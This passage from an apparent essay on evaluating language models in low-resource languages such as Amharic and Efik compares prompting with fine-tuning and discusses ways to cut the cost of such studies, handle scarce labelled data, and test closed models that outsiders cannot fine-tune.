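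Scores rose by 39 points in Amharic and 15 in English from the ordinary prompt to the best fine-tuned model. The larger gain doesn't show that fine-tuning mainly made up for weak Amharic, because the model had far more room to improve in Amharic. Errors fell by about two thirds in both languages, from 59% to 20% in Amharic and from 22% to 7% in English. By that measure, the better methods helped no more in Amharic than in English, and the whole improvement could have come from learning how the annotators chose topics. Readers need the English scores as well as the Amharic ones to see this.

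### Cost, scarce data and closed models

The most obvious objection to this design is its cost. Lu and colleagues needed over $30,000 in API credits for their translation study, which they call a significant barrier for people who work on low-resource languages. Testing ten languages in two directions with four models and ten prompt sizes requires up to 800,000 translations, not counting their other experiments.

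A team could avoid most of that expense by stopping at 250 retrieved examples and, going by Gemini's average scores, would lose less than a point. The cost of a prompt rises roughly with its length, and the prompts with 500 and 1,000 examples contain more than three quarters of all the examples across the ten sizes. Testing on fewer sentences is a worse way to save money, since using 250 of the 997 would double the margin of error. Lu and colleagues have also released all their results so that others don't have to pay to produce them again.

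A team can reduce the number of fine-tuning runs in a similar way. Trying every combination of four learning rates, four training sizes and five seeds takes 80 runs per language. If the team instead picks the learning rate once, with a single run at each rate, and keeps it for every size, it needs only 24. The best rate may change with the amount of data, so this may slightly understate what fine-tuning can achieve at some sizes. A small number of runs divided evenly among languages still gives a better comparison than a large number done mostly in English.

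Scarce labelled data is a harder problem. If a team has 200 labelled sentences and sets aside 100 for testing and 50 for validation, only 50 are left for training, and the test score has a margin of error of 10 points. Rotating the data, as Parshakov did with the stories, lets the team test on all 200 sentences. This reduces the margin to about 7 points but requires training five models instead of one. If there is still too little data to choose a prompt fairly, the team can fix one in advance, as Lu and colleagues did, or choose one using a related language that has more data.

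Researchers may also do better to spend money on more test questions than on more training examples, because if the test is too small, they can't tell whether a thousand labelled training sentences helped. An organisation that just needs a working system would probably benefit more from the training examples.

Outsiders usually can't fine-tune closed models. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on Kalamang, but Lu and colleagues describe fine-tuning as typically not an option for the large commercial models. Researchers who can't fine-tune a model can still test it with many worked examples, several prompts and different thinking settings. They should then report the best score as "the best we got by prompting" and leave open how much fine-tuning would add.

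Running both methods on an open model gives some idea of what a closed model's prompted score might miss. In Lu and colleagues' Efik test, fine-tuning added less than a point to Gemma 3's score once the prompt had 250 examples, so a heavily prompted closed model might not have much more to gain on that task either. But the gain could differ considerably for another model or task, so researchers should not add it to a closed model's score as a correction.

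The developers could fill this gap. They have the weights, and fine-tuning on a few hundred public examples in each of ten languages would take very little work compared with training the model. Publishing the score for each language would take even less, since they must have calculated those scores to get the average.
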